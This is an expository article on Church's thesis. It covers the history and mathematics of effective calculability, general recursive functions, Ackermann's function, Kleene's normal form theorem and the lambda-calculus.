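# Church's Thesis: Effective Calculability and General Recursion

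## What Church proposed in 1935

On 19 April 1935 Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, proposed to the American Mathematical Society an exact definition of the "effectively calculable" functions, his term for the functions of whole numbers that a person can calculate by following rules. Mathematicians had relied on such calculation since antiquity without defining it exactly. Church identified these functions with the general recursive functions, an exactly defined class that Kurt Gödel had introduced in lectures at Princeton the year before. This identification became known as Church's thesis. It is a proposal, not a theorem, though Church presented related theorems alongside it and used it to argue that some problems about whole numbers have no general method of solution.

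The full paper followed a year later. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proposed a definition of effective calculability to match what he called a "somewhat vague intuitive notion". He thought the definition was justified, but only as far as anyone can justify choosing a formal definition for an intuitive idea.

### Functions and effective methods

In Church's usage, a function of positive integers takes one or more positive integers and returns a positive integer for every choice of arguments. Addition qualifies, but subtraction does not, because 2 − 5 is not a positive integer. Replacing every result below 1 with 1 makes subtraction qualify too. Shen (2020), in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky*, notes that the founding papers of 1936 treat only functions that have a value for every argument, and that functions that are undefined for some arguments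 were introduced in a 1938 paper by Church's student Stephen Kleene.

A function is effectively calculable if an effective method yields its values. "Effective" is a term of art here and has nothing to do with efficiency. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an effective method has four marks:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each expressed in finitely many symbols.
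2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result in finitely many steps.
3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The standard example is the truth-table test, which a clerk could carry out without knowing what the logical symbols mean. Formulas in propositional logic combine letters such as p and q using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever truth values its letters have. To test "if p and q, then p", one writes down the four possible combinations of truth values for p and q, works out the value of the whole formula for each, and checks whether any result is false. None is, so the formula is a tautology.

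Each further letter doubles the number of rows. Ten letters need 1,024 rows, and sixty need more than a billion billion, too many for anyone to write out. The test still counts as effective because the third mark requires only that it be possible in principle. A function can be calculable in Church's sense even if nobody has the time or paper to calculate it.

The fourth mark is the weakest in the list because it excludes ingenuity without defining it. In practice people agree about particular cases, but they judge each one by inspection. Kleene (1943), in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers*, called the recognition that a procedure is effective "a subjective affair".

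### Decision problems and Gödel numbers

A decision problem asks for an effective method that answers yes or no to every question of a given kind. Church put such problems in terms of functions: find an effectively calculable function that has the value 2 exactly when the answer is yes. One of his examples comes from Fermat. Given any positive integer n, are there positive integers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ? As Church remarked, the problem becomes trivial if one drops the words "effectively calculable". There is certainly some function that equals 2 where the equation has a solution and 1 where it has none; the trouble in 1936 was that nobody knew how to work out its values. (Since Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, anyone can: the value is 2 for n = 1 and n = 2, and 1 from there on.)

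The decision problem that logicians of the time most wanted to solve was to find a method of telling whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed it in 1928 and called it the main problem of mathematical logic. Church's definition covers only functions of positive integers, but it can be applied to this problem because Gödel had shown in 1931 how to replace formulas by numbers.

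A toy version shows how it works. Let the symbol "1" have the code 1, "+" the code 2 and "=" the code 3. The formula "1 = 1" then has the codes 1, 3, 1. Use these as exponents on the first three prime numbers and multiply:

2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270.

The number 270 is the Gödel number of the formula. To recover the formula, one factors 270, reads off the exponents 1, 3, 1 and writes down the corresponding symbols. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so no other string of symbols can have the same number. Some numbers, such as 10 = 2 × 5, which skips the prime 3, stand for no string. Others, such as 216 = 2³ × 3³, stand for a string ("= =") that is not a proper formula. Both coding and decoding are effective. One can code a sequence of formulas, such as a proof, as a single number in the same way, using the numbers of the formulas as exponents.

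Church's own code was for the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that he had invented, and its numbers are much larger. The formula consisting of the single letter a has the number 2¹⁷, or 131,072. He gave three shapes of opening bracket one code and three shapes of closing bracket another, so two different strings may share a number, but no two well-formed formulas do. Such a code turns a question about every formula into a question about every number in a certain class, so the restriction to positive integers is only a slight limitation. Church compared the device to a familiar one in topology, where tables of numbers represent geometrical figures and a problem about surfaces or solids becomes a problem in arithmetic.

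### Why the informal notion was not enough

For a long time mathematicians did not need a general definition of a method, because they were looking for particular methods and recognised one when they found it. Kleene's example is the question of whether ax + by = c has a solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). For 3x + 5y = 7, neither x nor y can exceed 7, so checking all 64 pairs shows that there is no solution. The same finite search works for any positive a and b. Leopold Löwenheim's work of 1915 had similarly yielded a decision method for the part of first-order logic that deals only with properties, not relations.

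Proving that no effective method solves a problem requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of. A long record of failed attempts can't do this, so the proof has to rely on an exact statement that is true of all effective methods.

The first of the four marks is enough to show, without any such statement, that uncalculable functions exist. A finite list of instructions is a finite string of symbols. Given a fixed stock of symbols and a fixed way of reading them, one can put all such lists in order, shorter before longer and alphabetically within each length, so that each has a numbered position.

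The functions of one positive integer do not fit into any such sequence. Suppose someone claims to have arranged them all as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a new function d by the rule

d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

It differs from f₁ at the argument 1, from f₂ at the argument 2, and in general from fₙ at n, so it is missing from the sequence. There are therefore more functions than lists of instructions, and some functions have no method at all. (A reader may object that the rule for d looks like a method. It would be one if there were also an effective way to produce the sequence, with a method of calculation for each function in it. When the sequence consists of exactly the calculable functions, the argument shows that there can be no such way.)

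The counting argument gives no example of the kind Church wanted. The problems mathematicians pose all have finite descriptions, and counting cannot establish whether a particular one is calculable. Deutsch and Marshall (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alonzo Church*, stress that Church's main aim in the paper was to show that one particular problem has no solution. He defined calculability to prepare for that proof.

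### The thesis and its converse

Roughly, a function is general recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which one can derive its value, and only one value, for every argument. Church's paper has simply "recursive". His identification of the two classes contains two claims, which it is best to keep apart:

- Church's thesis: every effectively calculable function of positive integers is general recursive.
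- The converse of Church's thesis: every general recursive function of positive integers is effectively calculable.

Most writers regard the converse as the easy half. If a set of equations defines a function, a person can derive consequences from them in a fixed order until one gives the desired value. This procedure has the four marks. Church anticipated one objection, that the search counts as a calculation only if there is a constructive proof that it will end. He replied in a footnote that a reader with this worry should interpret the "there exists" in the definition constructively, and he left it to the reader to decide what that requires.

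The thesis proper is harder because it makes a claim about every effective method, and "effective method" is the informal term. As Deutsch and Marshall explain, the converse is enough to conclude that a method exists for a function shown to be general recursive, but the thesis is needed to conclude that no method exists for a function shown not to be. Every proof that a decision problem is unsolvable in the ordinary sense relies on the second inference, so a mistake in the thesis would do far more damage than a mistake in the converse.

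Church himself stated both directions of the thesis in a single sentence beginning "We now define". Read strictly as a stipulation, that sentence could not be false and would need no defence, yet Church gave two arguments that his definition leaves out no calculable function.

### What the paper proves

The theorems of the 1936 paper concern only exactly defined notions. Some are about the lambda-calculus, whose rules transform one formula into another by substitution. A formula has a normal form if the rules can transform it into a formula to which no further simplifying substitution applies.

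| Claim in the 1936 paper | Standing |
|---|---|
| The general recursive functions are exactly the lambda-definable functions, those whose values one can obtain by the substitution rules | Theorem (Church left many details to papers by Kleene) |
| No general recursive function tells, for every formula of the lambda-calculus, whether it has a normal form | Theorem |
| No general recursive function tells, for every pair of formulas, whether the rules transform one into the other | Theorem |
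| The effectively calculable functions are exactly the general recursive functions | Proposal |
| No effective method answers the question about normal forms or the question about pairs | Consequence of the theorems together with the thesis |

The first three rows would still hold even if somebody found a calculable function that is not general recursive. The last row would lose its support, and so would the word "unsolvable" in the paper's title. Deutsch and Marshall's supplement, *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, separates these two steps at the end of its proof sketch. It first shows mathematically that a certain set of numbers is not recursive, then uses the thesis to conclude that nobody can compute which numbers belong to it.

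Gödel had already suggested, in a footnote to his 1934 lectures that Szabo quotes in *Human and Machine Computation*, that sufficiently general recursions might yield every function that a finite procedure can compute. He added that this "cannot be proved, since the notion of finite computation is not defined". Some later logicians dispute that inference, but it was the common view in the 1930s.

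### Dates and names

According to Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* (1997), Church had formulated the thesis in terms of lambda-definability by February or March 1934, then changed to general recursiveness for the announcement in April 1935. He published a preliminary report as an abstract that year. The full paper appeared in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in April 1936, so many accounts date the thesis to 1936.

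Church claimed to be the first to propose identifying effective calculability with recursiveness, and the claim seems right, though Gödel deserves some credit. According to Church, Gödel raised the question of how the two are related in conversation; Church had earlier asked the same question about lambda-definability. Gödel's 1934 footnote reads like a statement of the thesis a year before Church's, but Shen cites a later letter in which Gödel wrote that he was "not at all convinced" at the time that his definition covered all possible recursions.

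The word "thesis" comes from Kleene, who stated as "Thesis I" in a 1943 paper that every effectively calculable function is general recursive, and credited the claim to Church. He called it "Church's thesis" in *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981), Kleene wrote that he had introduced the name in 1952, "or almost in 1943". In 1967 he also used "Church-Turing thesis" in connection with the version that Alan Turing had independently framed in terms of computing machines. Kleene applied the name "Church's thesis" only to the claim that every effectively calculable function is general recursive, whereas Church's sentence of 1936 had also asserted the converse.

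## General recursive functions

The simplest recursive definitions give a function's first value and a rule for getting from each value to the next. Hermann Grassmann in 1861 and Charles Sanders Peirce in 1881 defined addition in this way:

x + 0 = x
x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

To work out 2 + 3, one uses the second equation three times, which leaves 2 + 0 with three 1s to add, and then the first equation once. Multiplication is repeated addition, just as addition is the repeated adding of 1:

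x × 0 = 0
x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x.

Numbers begin with 0 here, as they do in Kleene's papers from 1936 on. Church began with 1, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

### Primitive recursion

Both definitions follow the same pattern. Starting from two functions f and g that one already has, primitive recursion yields a new function h:

h(x, 0) = f(x)
h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y)).

For addition, f(x) is x, and g adds 1 to its third argument. For multiplication, f(x) is 0, and g adds its first argument to its third. A function is primitive recursive if one can build it in finitely many steps from zero, the function that adds 1, and the functions that pick out one of their arguments. The only permitted steps are the recursion pattern used here for addition and multiplication, and composition, which uses the values of some functions as the arguments of another. Gödel used these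 functions in his 1931 incompleteness paper and called them "recursive". The Hungarian mathematician Rózsa Péter added "primitive" a few years later.

Despite their name, the primitive recursive functions are a large class. *Recursive Functions* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows through a chain of definitions that they include powers, factorials, the test for being prime, the coding and decoding of Gödel numbers, and almost every other function of whole numbers that ordinary mathematics uses. They also include searches with a limit known in advance. For example, one can find the next prime after x by trying x + 1, x + 2 and so on up to x! + 1, because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes guarantees one in that range. Péter showed that some patterns of recursion that look more powerful define no new functions. Each Fibonacci number, for instance, depends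 on the two before it, not just on the last one, yet the function that gives them is primitive recursive.

### Ackermann's function

Multiplication is repeated addition and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. The next operation repeats exponentiation, producing towers of powers, and one can go on like this forever. Each operation in the sequence is primitive recursive. In a lecture of 1925 Hilbert considered the function that takes the position in the sequence as a further argument, so that a single function covers all the operations at once. He wanted it for an attempted proof of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* warns against reading the later theory of computability back into the lecture. Wilhelm Ackermann published the proof that this function is not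 primitive recursive in 1928. Most textbooks now use a simpler function with two arguments, which Péter introduced in 1935 and which usually goes under Ackermann's name all the same:

A(0, n) = n + 1, for every n
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1), for every m
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)), for every m and n.

The third equation is unusual because A occurs inside its own argument, but the calculation always ends. Suppose that A(m, n) has a value for a certain m and every n. Then A(m + 1, 0) has a value, because it equals A(m, 1). If A(m + 1, n) has the value k, then A(m + 1, n + 1) equals A(m, k), which also has a value. So each row of the following table is complete if the row above it is, and the first row is clearly complete.

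| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| m = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| m = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| m = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 |

Row 2 is 2n + 3, and row 3 is 2^(n+3) − 3. In row 4 the third entry already has 19,729 digits.

Why can't primitive recursion produce this function? Mayr (2021), in *Ackermann function*, gives a short proof. The main step is to show that every primitive recursive function stays below some fixed row: for each such f there is a number M with f(x) < A(M, x) for every x. (If f has several arguments, x on the right is the largest of them.) The proof needs two facts about A. It increases in each argument, and applying one row after another never gets beyond a row a little further down:

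A(k, A(m, n)) < A(k + m + 2, n).

One then checks that the bound survives every way of building a primitive recursive function.

1. The starting functions lie below row 0 or row 1. Adding 1 to x, for instance, gives less than A(1, x), which is x + 2.
2. In a composition g(h(x)), suppose that g stays below row G and h below row H. Then g(h(x)) is less than A(G, A(H, x)), and so less than A(G + H + 2, x).
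3. Suppose that h comes from f and g by primitive recursion, with f below row F and g below row G. Let R be one more than the larger of F and G. Then h(x, y) < A(R, x + y). This holds for y = 0 because R is greater than F. Each further round applies g once, which raises the bound to at most A(R − 1, A(R, x + y)), and by the third equation for A that is exactly A(R, x + y + 1). Since x + y is less than A(2, z), where z is the larger of x and y, the second fact puts h below row R + 4.

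Suppose that A were primitive recursive. Then A(n, n) would be a primitive recursive function of n, so there would be some M such that A(n, n) < A(M, n) for every n. Taking n = M gives A(M, M) < A(M, M), which is impossible.

Yet A is calculable by any reasonable standard, since a clerk with the three equations and enough paper could find any value without ingenuity. Primitive recursion is therefore too narrow to define effective calculability. One could also permit Ackermann's kind of recursion on two arguments, then recursion on three, and so on, a hierarchy Péter studied in the 1930s. But any such list of patterns might still leave out some calculable functions.

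### Functions defined by equations

The definition that Church used prescribes no pattern of recursion. It admits any finite set of equations, provided that one can derive the right values from them. The expressions in the equations consist of a symbol for the first number, a symbol S for "the next number after", variables, and letters for functions. A numeral is the first symbol with some number of S's applied to it, so that with 0 as the first number, 2 is short for S(S(0)). From the given equations one may derive others by two rules:

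- Substitution: put a numeral for a variable, in all the places where the variable occurs in an equation.
- Replacement: if one has derived an equation between two expressions, put either expression for the other in any derived equation.

Church then required that, for each function letter in the set of equations and each choice of numerals as arguments, exactly one numeral be derivable as the value. He also required that no equation between two different numerals be derivable. A function is general recursive if some finite set of equations that meets these requirements defines it.

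Many sets of equations do not determine exactly one value for each argument. For example, one can derive 0 = 1 from the pair f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1, but no value of f from f(x) = f(x). The three equations for A do determine exactly one value. The argument about the rows of the table shows that each value is derivable, and no second value can be derived because the rules lead only from true equations to true ones.

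Here is a derivation of A(2, 1) = 5. In the official notation the equations are:

(a) A(0, n) = S(n)
(b) A(S(m), 0) = A(m, 1)
(c) A(S(m), S(n)) = A(m, A(S(m), n)).

Where an equation has two variables, the table puts both substitutions on one line.

| Line | Equation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) | (b), with m = 0 |
| 2 | A(0, 1) = 2 | (a), with n = 1 |
| 3 | A(1, 0) = 2 | replacement in 1, using 2 |
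| 4 | A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) | (c), with m = 0, n = 0 |
| 5 | A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) | replacement in 4, using 3 |
| 6 | A(0, 2) = 3 | (a), with n = 2 |
| 7 | A(1, 1) = 3 | replacement in 5, using 6 |
| 8 | A(2, 0) = A(1, 1) | (b), with m = 1 |
| 9 | A(2, 0) = 3 | replacement in 8, using 7 |
| 10 | A(1, 2) = A(0, A(1, 1)) | (c), with m = 0, n = 1 |
| 11 | A(1, 2) = A(0, 3) | replacement in 10, using 7 |
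| 12 | A(0, 3) = 4 | (a), with n = 3 |
| 13 | A(1, 2) = 4 | replacement in 11, using 12 |
| 14 | A(1, 3) = A(0, A(1, 2)) | (c), with m = 0, n = 2 |
| 15 | A(1, 3) = A(0, 4) | replacement in 14, using 13 |
| 16 | A(0, 4) = 5 | (a), with n = 4 |
| 17 | A(1, 3) = 5 | replacement in 15, using 16 |
| 18 | A(2, 1) = A(1, A(2, 0)) | (c), with m = 1, n = 0 |
| 19 | A(2, 1) = A(1, 3) | replacement in 18, using 9 |
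| 20 | A(2, 1) = 5 | replacement in 19, using 17 |

Whoever chose these lines picked steps that lead to the goal. A search in a fixed order doesn't require this foresight, and it makes every general recursive function calculable. The search is too slow to be practical and derives useless equations such as A(0, 7) = 8 along the way, but Church's requirement guarantees that it will reach the value.

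### What Herbrand suggested and what Gödel changed

Church credited the definition to Gödel's 1934 Princeton lectures and, through them, to the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Herbrand had written to Gödel on 7 April 1931, and Gödel replied on 25 July, two days before Herbrand died. By Gödel's account, Herbrand suggested taking an unknown function and some known ones, substituting them in one another in any way, and setting some of the resulting expressions equal. If exactly one function solves the equations, that function is recursive.

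Gödel made two changes. The first was a restriction on the form of the left-hand sides. The second, which mattered far more, was to require that for any given arguments one can derive exactly one value by stated rules. A unique solution isn't enough for that. Take the equation

f(x) = f(x) + f(x),

together with the equations for addition. Zero is the only natural number that equals its own double, so the equation has exactly one solution, the function that is 0 everywhere. But no amount of substitution and replacement will yield f(3) = 0. To find the value one has to notice something about doubling, and an effective method mustn't depend on noticing things. Gödel later told the historian of logic Jean van Heijenoort that specifying the rules was what had produced "a mathematically workable and fruitful concept", as Szabo reports. Gödel also dropped a condition of Herbrand's, that one must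 prove by especially elementary means that the function always has a value.

It is doubtful how much of the reported suggestion was Herbrand's. Sieg (2005) observes in *Only two letters* that Gödel's report of the letter did not agree with what Herbrand was publishing at the time, and Szabo thinks that Gödel was mistaken in crediting Herbrand with the definition. The version in Church's paper also owes something to Kleene, who put the equations for the known functions and the unknown one into a single system. Gödel's replacement rule was narrower than Church's, but Kleene's results imply that both versions define the same functions.

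Gödel's lectures were about incompleteness, and he wanted a precise account of recursion that would cover more than the primitive kind. Zach points out in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that Gödel at first offered general recursiveness only as an analysis of "recursive", not of "effectively computable". Even that was tentative. In a 1965 letter to the logician Martin Davis, Gödel explained that his 1934 footnote had equated finite procedures with recursive ones without assuming that his definition captured every kind of recursion. His doubt was reasonable, given how comprehensive primitive recursion had seemed only ten years earlier. By the end of the 1930s he had given up this doubt, and he credited Turing's work with settling the matter.

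### Unbounded search and the normal form

Kleene arrived at the same class of functions in another way. As a doctoral student in 1932, he was trying hard to think of further kinds of effective definition, and he had the idea of searching for the least number with a given property without fixing a limit beforehand. He later wrote this operation as μy, read "the least y such that". If one can effectively decide whether R(x, y) holds, then to find μy R(x, y) one tests y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first y for which it holds.

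The search for the least y such that y × y = x stops at 3 when x = 9. When x = 10 it never stops, although simple arithmetic shows that no y above 4 can work. If a search of this kind has a suitable y to find for every x, it defines a function with a value for every argument. Kleene regarded such a function as effectively calculable even if nobody can say in advance how far the search will go. The search for the next prime after x, by contrast, never has to go beyond x! + 1.

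In 1936 he proved that unbounded search is all that primitive recursion lacks. By his normal form theorem, for every general recursive function φ of one argument there is a number e such that, for every x,

φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- e is the Gödel number of a set of equations that defines φ.
- x is the argument.
- y runs through the natural numbers, some of which are Gödel numbers of derivations.
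- T(e, x, y) holds if y is the number of a correct derivation, from the equations with number e, whose last line gives a value for φ at x.
- μy picks the least such y.
- U takes the number of a derivation and returns the value in its last line.

T and U are the same for all functions of one argument, and only e changes. For functions of two arguments T has one more place. The twenty-line derivation above, written as a single enormous number y, makes T(e, 2, 1, y) true when e is the number of the equations for A, and U(y) is then 5. (The least y may belong to a different derivation, but its last line will give 5 too.)

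T and U are primitive recursive. Finding a derivation may take any amount of searching, but checking one is a limited task, since one only has to confirm that each line is a given equation or follows from earlier lines by one of the two rules. The theorem separates these two parts of a calculation and shows that the search is what keeps A from being primitive recursive. If a primitive recursive function bounded the search for y, the whole formula would define a primitive recursive function, so no such bound exists for A.

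Kleene wanted the theorem in order to prove that every general recursive function is lambda-definable. He already knew how to carry out primitive recursion and unbounded search in the lambda-calculus. His 1936 version listed derivable equations instead of derivations; the version above dates from 1943. The 1936 paper also introduced what are now called recursively enumerable sets, whose members can be listed by a general recursive function. One example is the set of numbers assigned to the equations derivable from a given finite set of equations.

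### The diagonal objection

The diagonal argument that proved the existence of uncalculable functions can also show that a proposed definition of the calculable functions is too narrow. If one can effectively list the functions that satisfy the definition, with a method of calculation for each, then the function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, where fₙ is the nth function listed, is calculable but does not satisfy the definition.

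Against primitive recursion the trick works. Each primitive recursive function has a finite definition that shows how to build it from the starting functions, and one can tell by inspection whether a string of symbols is such a definition. So one can list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions of one argument and number the functions g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. To calculate

d(n) = gₙ(n) + 1,

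one finds the nth definition, works out the value of that function at n, and adds 1. If d were primitive recursive, it would be gⱼ for some j, and then gⱼ(j) would equal gⱼ(j) + 1. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published this argument in 1934. It makes no use of rates of growth, and it does as much damage to each extension of primitive recursion in Péter's hierarchy. Adding d itself to the starting functions doesn't help either, because one can list the enlarged class and diagonalise again.

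One can list all finite sets of equations, but most of them do not define a function with a value for every argument, and these must be struck out before the same diagonal argument can be applied to the general recursive functions. If fₙ has no value at n, the instruction "find fₙ(n) and add 1" leads to a search that never ends, so d has no value at n either.

Could there be an effective way to strike them out? Suppose that a general recursive function gave, for each n, the number eₙ of a set of equations defining a general recursive function of one argument, and that every such function turned up somewhere in the list. Then, by the normal form theorem,

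d(n) = U(μy T(eₙ, n, y)) + 1.

The right-hand side uses only primitive recursive functions, the function that gives eₙ, and a search that always succeeds, so d is general recursive. Then d is at some position j on the list, so d(j) = d(j) + 1. This is impossible, so the numbers of the sets of equations that define general recursive functions of one argument do not form a recursively enumerable set.

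This proof excludes only lists that a general recursive function produces. There might still be an effective list of another kind, and ruling that out would require assuming Church's thesis, so the proof can't establish the thesis. It still defeats the objection, because a critic who uses diagonalisation to get a calculable function that is not general recursive must already have such a function, namely the one that produces the list.

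No general recursive test can tell, for every set of equations, whether it meets Church's demand, because such a test would immediately give an effective list of the general recursive functions, which cannot exist. Each case needs its own proof, as with the rows of Ackermann's table, and some later critics pressed the question of what sort of proof will do. Any definition that covers exactly the calculable functions with a value for every argument has the same limitation, since those functions have no effective list.

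When Church first proposed his thesis, then for the lambda-definable functions, Kleene "sat down to disprove it" by diagonalising out of the class. He soon saw that he could not carry out the diagonal construction effectively, and became "overnight a supporter of the thesis". The failure of one attack is modest evidence, but Kleene had expected this one to succeed, and it does succeed against any definition whose functions can be effectively listed.

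### Partial recursive functions

In work done in 1936 and published in 1938, Kleene dropped the requirement that a function have a value for every argument. He let e be the number of any set of equations from which one can derive at most one value for each argument, and defined φₑ(x) as the result of the search in the normal form theorem if the search ends. If it doesn't end, φₑ has no value at x. The functions φₑ are called the partial recursive functions. The name is a little misleading, because they include the general recursive functions, which have a value for every argument.

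One can list these functions effectively. If one lets numbers that do not stand for a suitable set of equations produce a search that never succeeds, then every number e has its function φₑ, with nothing to strike out. So the diagonal function

d(x) = φₓ(x) + 1

is itself partial recursive: one carries out the search for φₓ(x) and, if it ends, adds 1. It follows that d is φⱼ for some j. At the argument j the definition seems to require that φⱼ(j) = φⱼ(j) + 1, which was a contradiction for the primitive recursive functions. Here it shows only that φⱼ has no value at j. The calculation of d(j) calls for the calculation of d(j), and never finishes.

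Filling the gaps in d, for example with the value 0, does not bring the contradiction back, because the resulting function is well defined but not general recursive. The same is true of any other way of filling the gaps. Suppose a general recursive function f agreed with d wherever d has a value. Then f is φₖ for some k, and it has a value at k. But d(k) = φₖ(k) + 1 = f(k) + 1, so f and d disagree at k.

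In 1936 Church had called a function that is undefined for some arguments "potentially recursive" if some general recursive function agrees with it wherever it is defined. The diagonal function d is calculable wherever it is defined, but no general recursive function agrees with it at all those arguments. Kleene's partial recursive functions therefore include some that are not potentially recursive.

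## Lambda-definability and the agreement of definitions

Church first formulated his thesis for the lambda-definable functions, which he and Kleene had reached through a notation for functions, without using equations. The expression x² + 1 is ambiguous. In "x² + 1 is never less than 1" it stands for a number, whatever x is, but in "x² + 1 has the same value for x and −x" it stands for the function as a whole. Church wrote the function as λx[x² + 1]. To apply it to 3, we substitute 3 for x, which gives 3² + 1.

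The lambda-calculus is what remains of this notation after one removes the numbers, the squares and the plus sign. It has three kinds of formula:

- variables: a, b, c and so on;
- applications: F(X), the function F applied to the argument X, where F and X are any formulas;
- abstractions: λx[M], the function that takes x to M, where M is a formula that contains x.

A function of two arguments takes them one at a time. F(X, Y) is short for F(X)(Y), and λxy[M] is short for λx[λy[M]].

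Calculation consists of substitution. One may replace λx[M](N) by M with N in place of x, so that λx[x(b)](a) becomes a(b). Sometimes one has to rename a variable first. Applying λx[λy[x(y)]] to y should give the function that applies y to its argument, but direct substitution gives λy[y(y)], which applies every argument to itself. Renaming the inner y to z first gives the correct result, λz[y(z)]. Church's rules also allow substitution in reverse, though a calculation never requires it.

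A formula is in normal form when it has no part of the shape λx[M](N), so that no substitution is left to make. Some formulas have no normal form. In λx[x(x)](λx[x(x)]), for example, the only possible substitution gives back the same formula. Church and his student J. Barkley Rosser proved that a formula has at most one normal form, apart from the choice of variables, and that if it has one, any series of substitutions will eventually reach it. A clerk can therefore find it without using judgement, by always making the leftmost possible substitution.

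### Numbers as repetition

Church represented the positive integers by formulas for doing something once, twice, three times and so on:

1 = λfx[f(x)]
2 = λfx[f(f(x))]
3 = λfx[f(f(f(x)))].

A function of positive integers is lambda-definable if there is a formula F such that, whenever the function has the value r for the argument m, substitution turns F applied to the numeral for m into the numeral for r. The formula for "add 1" is λnfx[f(n(f, x))], which applies f to x n times and then once more. The table shows the calculation of 1 + 1, with different letters in the numeral 1 to keep the variables apart.

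| Formula | Substitution |
|---|---|
| λnfx[f(n(f, x))](λgy[g(y)]) | none yet: this is "add 1" applied to 1 |
| λfx[f(λgy[g(y)](f, x))] | the numeral 1 for n |
| λfx[f(λy[f(y)](x))] | f for g |
| λfx[f(f(x))] | x for y |

The last line is the numeral 2. Addition is now easy, since m + n is the result of applying "add 1" n times to m.

Subtracting 1 is much harder, because a numeral can only repeat things, and it isn't obvious how repeating something n times could yield n − 1. Kleene ran into the problem in January 1932, when he set out to develop arithmetic in Church's notation. He first chose different numerals that made it easy. Church turned them down because his own were designed for definitions that proceed by repetition. The solution came to Kleene a little later in a dentist's office. Take the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeat the step

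(a, b, c) → (b, c, c + 1).

The triples that follow are (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5). Their first members are 1, 1, 2, 3, the predecessors of 1, 2, 3, 4 if 1 counts as its own predecessor. When Kleene brought him this result, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no such formula existed.

After that the two of them looked for the limits of the method. They kept thinking of calculable functions, and of operations that turn calculable functions into other calculable functions, and Kleene kept finding formulas for them. At a concert in the spring of 1932 he saw how to build a formula that gives one chosen result when applied to 1 and another when applied to 2, which made definitions by cases possible. He then found formulas for primitive recursion, and after that for unbounded search.

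### How Church came to the thesis

The lambda-calculus was originally part of a system of logic that Church published in 1932 and 1933, which he hoped would become a new foundation for mathematics. The full system also had symbols for negation, conjunction and existence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church hoped to avoid the paradoxes of set theory by limiting the use of free variables and of the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

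Gödel wrote to Church in 1932 to ask whether Church's system could be proved consistent relative to *Principia Mathematica*, the standard system of the day. In a reply that Zach quotes, Church said that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia* was empirical, because people had used it for some time without finding a contradiction. He thought the same amount of work on his own system should provide equally strong evidence.

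Kleene and Rosser did much of that work and found a contradiction. They suspected it in the autumn of 1933, established it the following spring and published the proof in 1935. Kleene had to rewrite his doctoral thesis, but his results about lambda-definable functions survived because they depend only on the substitution rules, not on the faulty axioms. As the full system began to look inconsistent, Church started to speak of lambda-definability as a notion of number theory that was important apart from any logic.

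According to Soare's *Computability and Recursion*, Church proposed to Gödel around March 1934 that the effectively calculable functions are the lambda-definable ones. Kleene's overnight conversion to the thesis probably happened in the same weeks. He recalled in an interview for Princeton University that he spent the autumn term on his family's farm in Maine and returned on 7 February.

On 29 November 1935 Church told Kleene in a letter that Gödel had regarded the proposal to define effective calculability as lambda-definability "as thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had replied that if Gödel would propose any definition of effective calculability that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. Gödel's own suggestion was to look for axioms about calculability. He then introduced the general recursive functions in his Princeton lectures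 in spring 1934. He did not offer them as an answer to Church's challenge, but they all turned out to be lambda-definable, so Church could have claimed to win it. The letter is Church's account, written more than a year later, and the words Kleene quotes from it do not include Gödel's reasons. Perhaps he objected that the evidence in early 1934 was a list of functions Kleene had succeeded in lambda-defining, with no reason in the substitution rules to expect that his successes would always continue.

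In April 1935 Church announced the thesis for the general recursive functions instead. A footnote in his paper says that, with slight modifications, lambda-definability alone would have been enough for his theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* concludes from this footnote that his reasons for the change were not purely mathematical and that he was probably reacting to Gödel's doubts. Soare also presents the change as a consequence of Gödel's rejection. If Church hoped to persuade Gödel this way, he failed, since Gödel remained unconvinced even after the 1936 paper appeared with Gödel's own definition in it.

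Zach suggests another reason, Kleene's proof that the two classes of functions are the same. The proof helps explain why Church went public when he did, but it cannot explain why he stated the thesis in terms of general recursion, since it allowed him to use either class. Kleene's memoir offers a motive for that choice, though he mentions it only as his own. Audiences between 1933 and 1935 had given his talks on lambda-definability "rather chilly receptions", and he switched to general recursion because it seemed closest to traditional mathematics.

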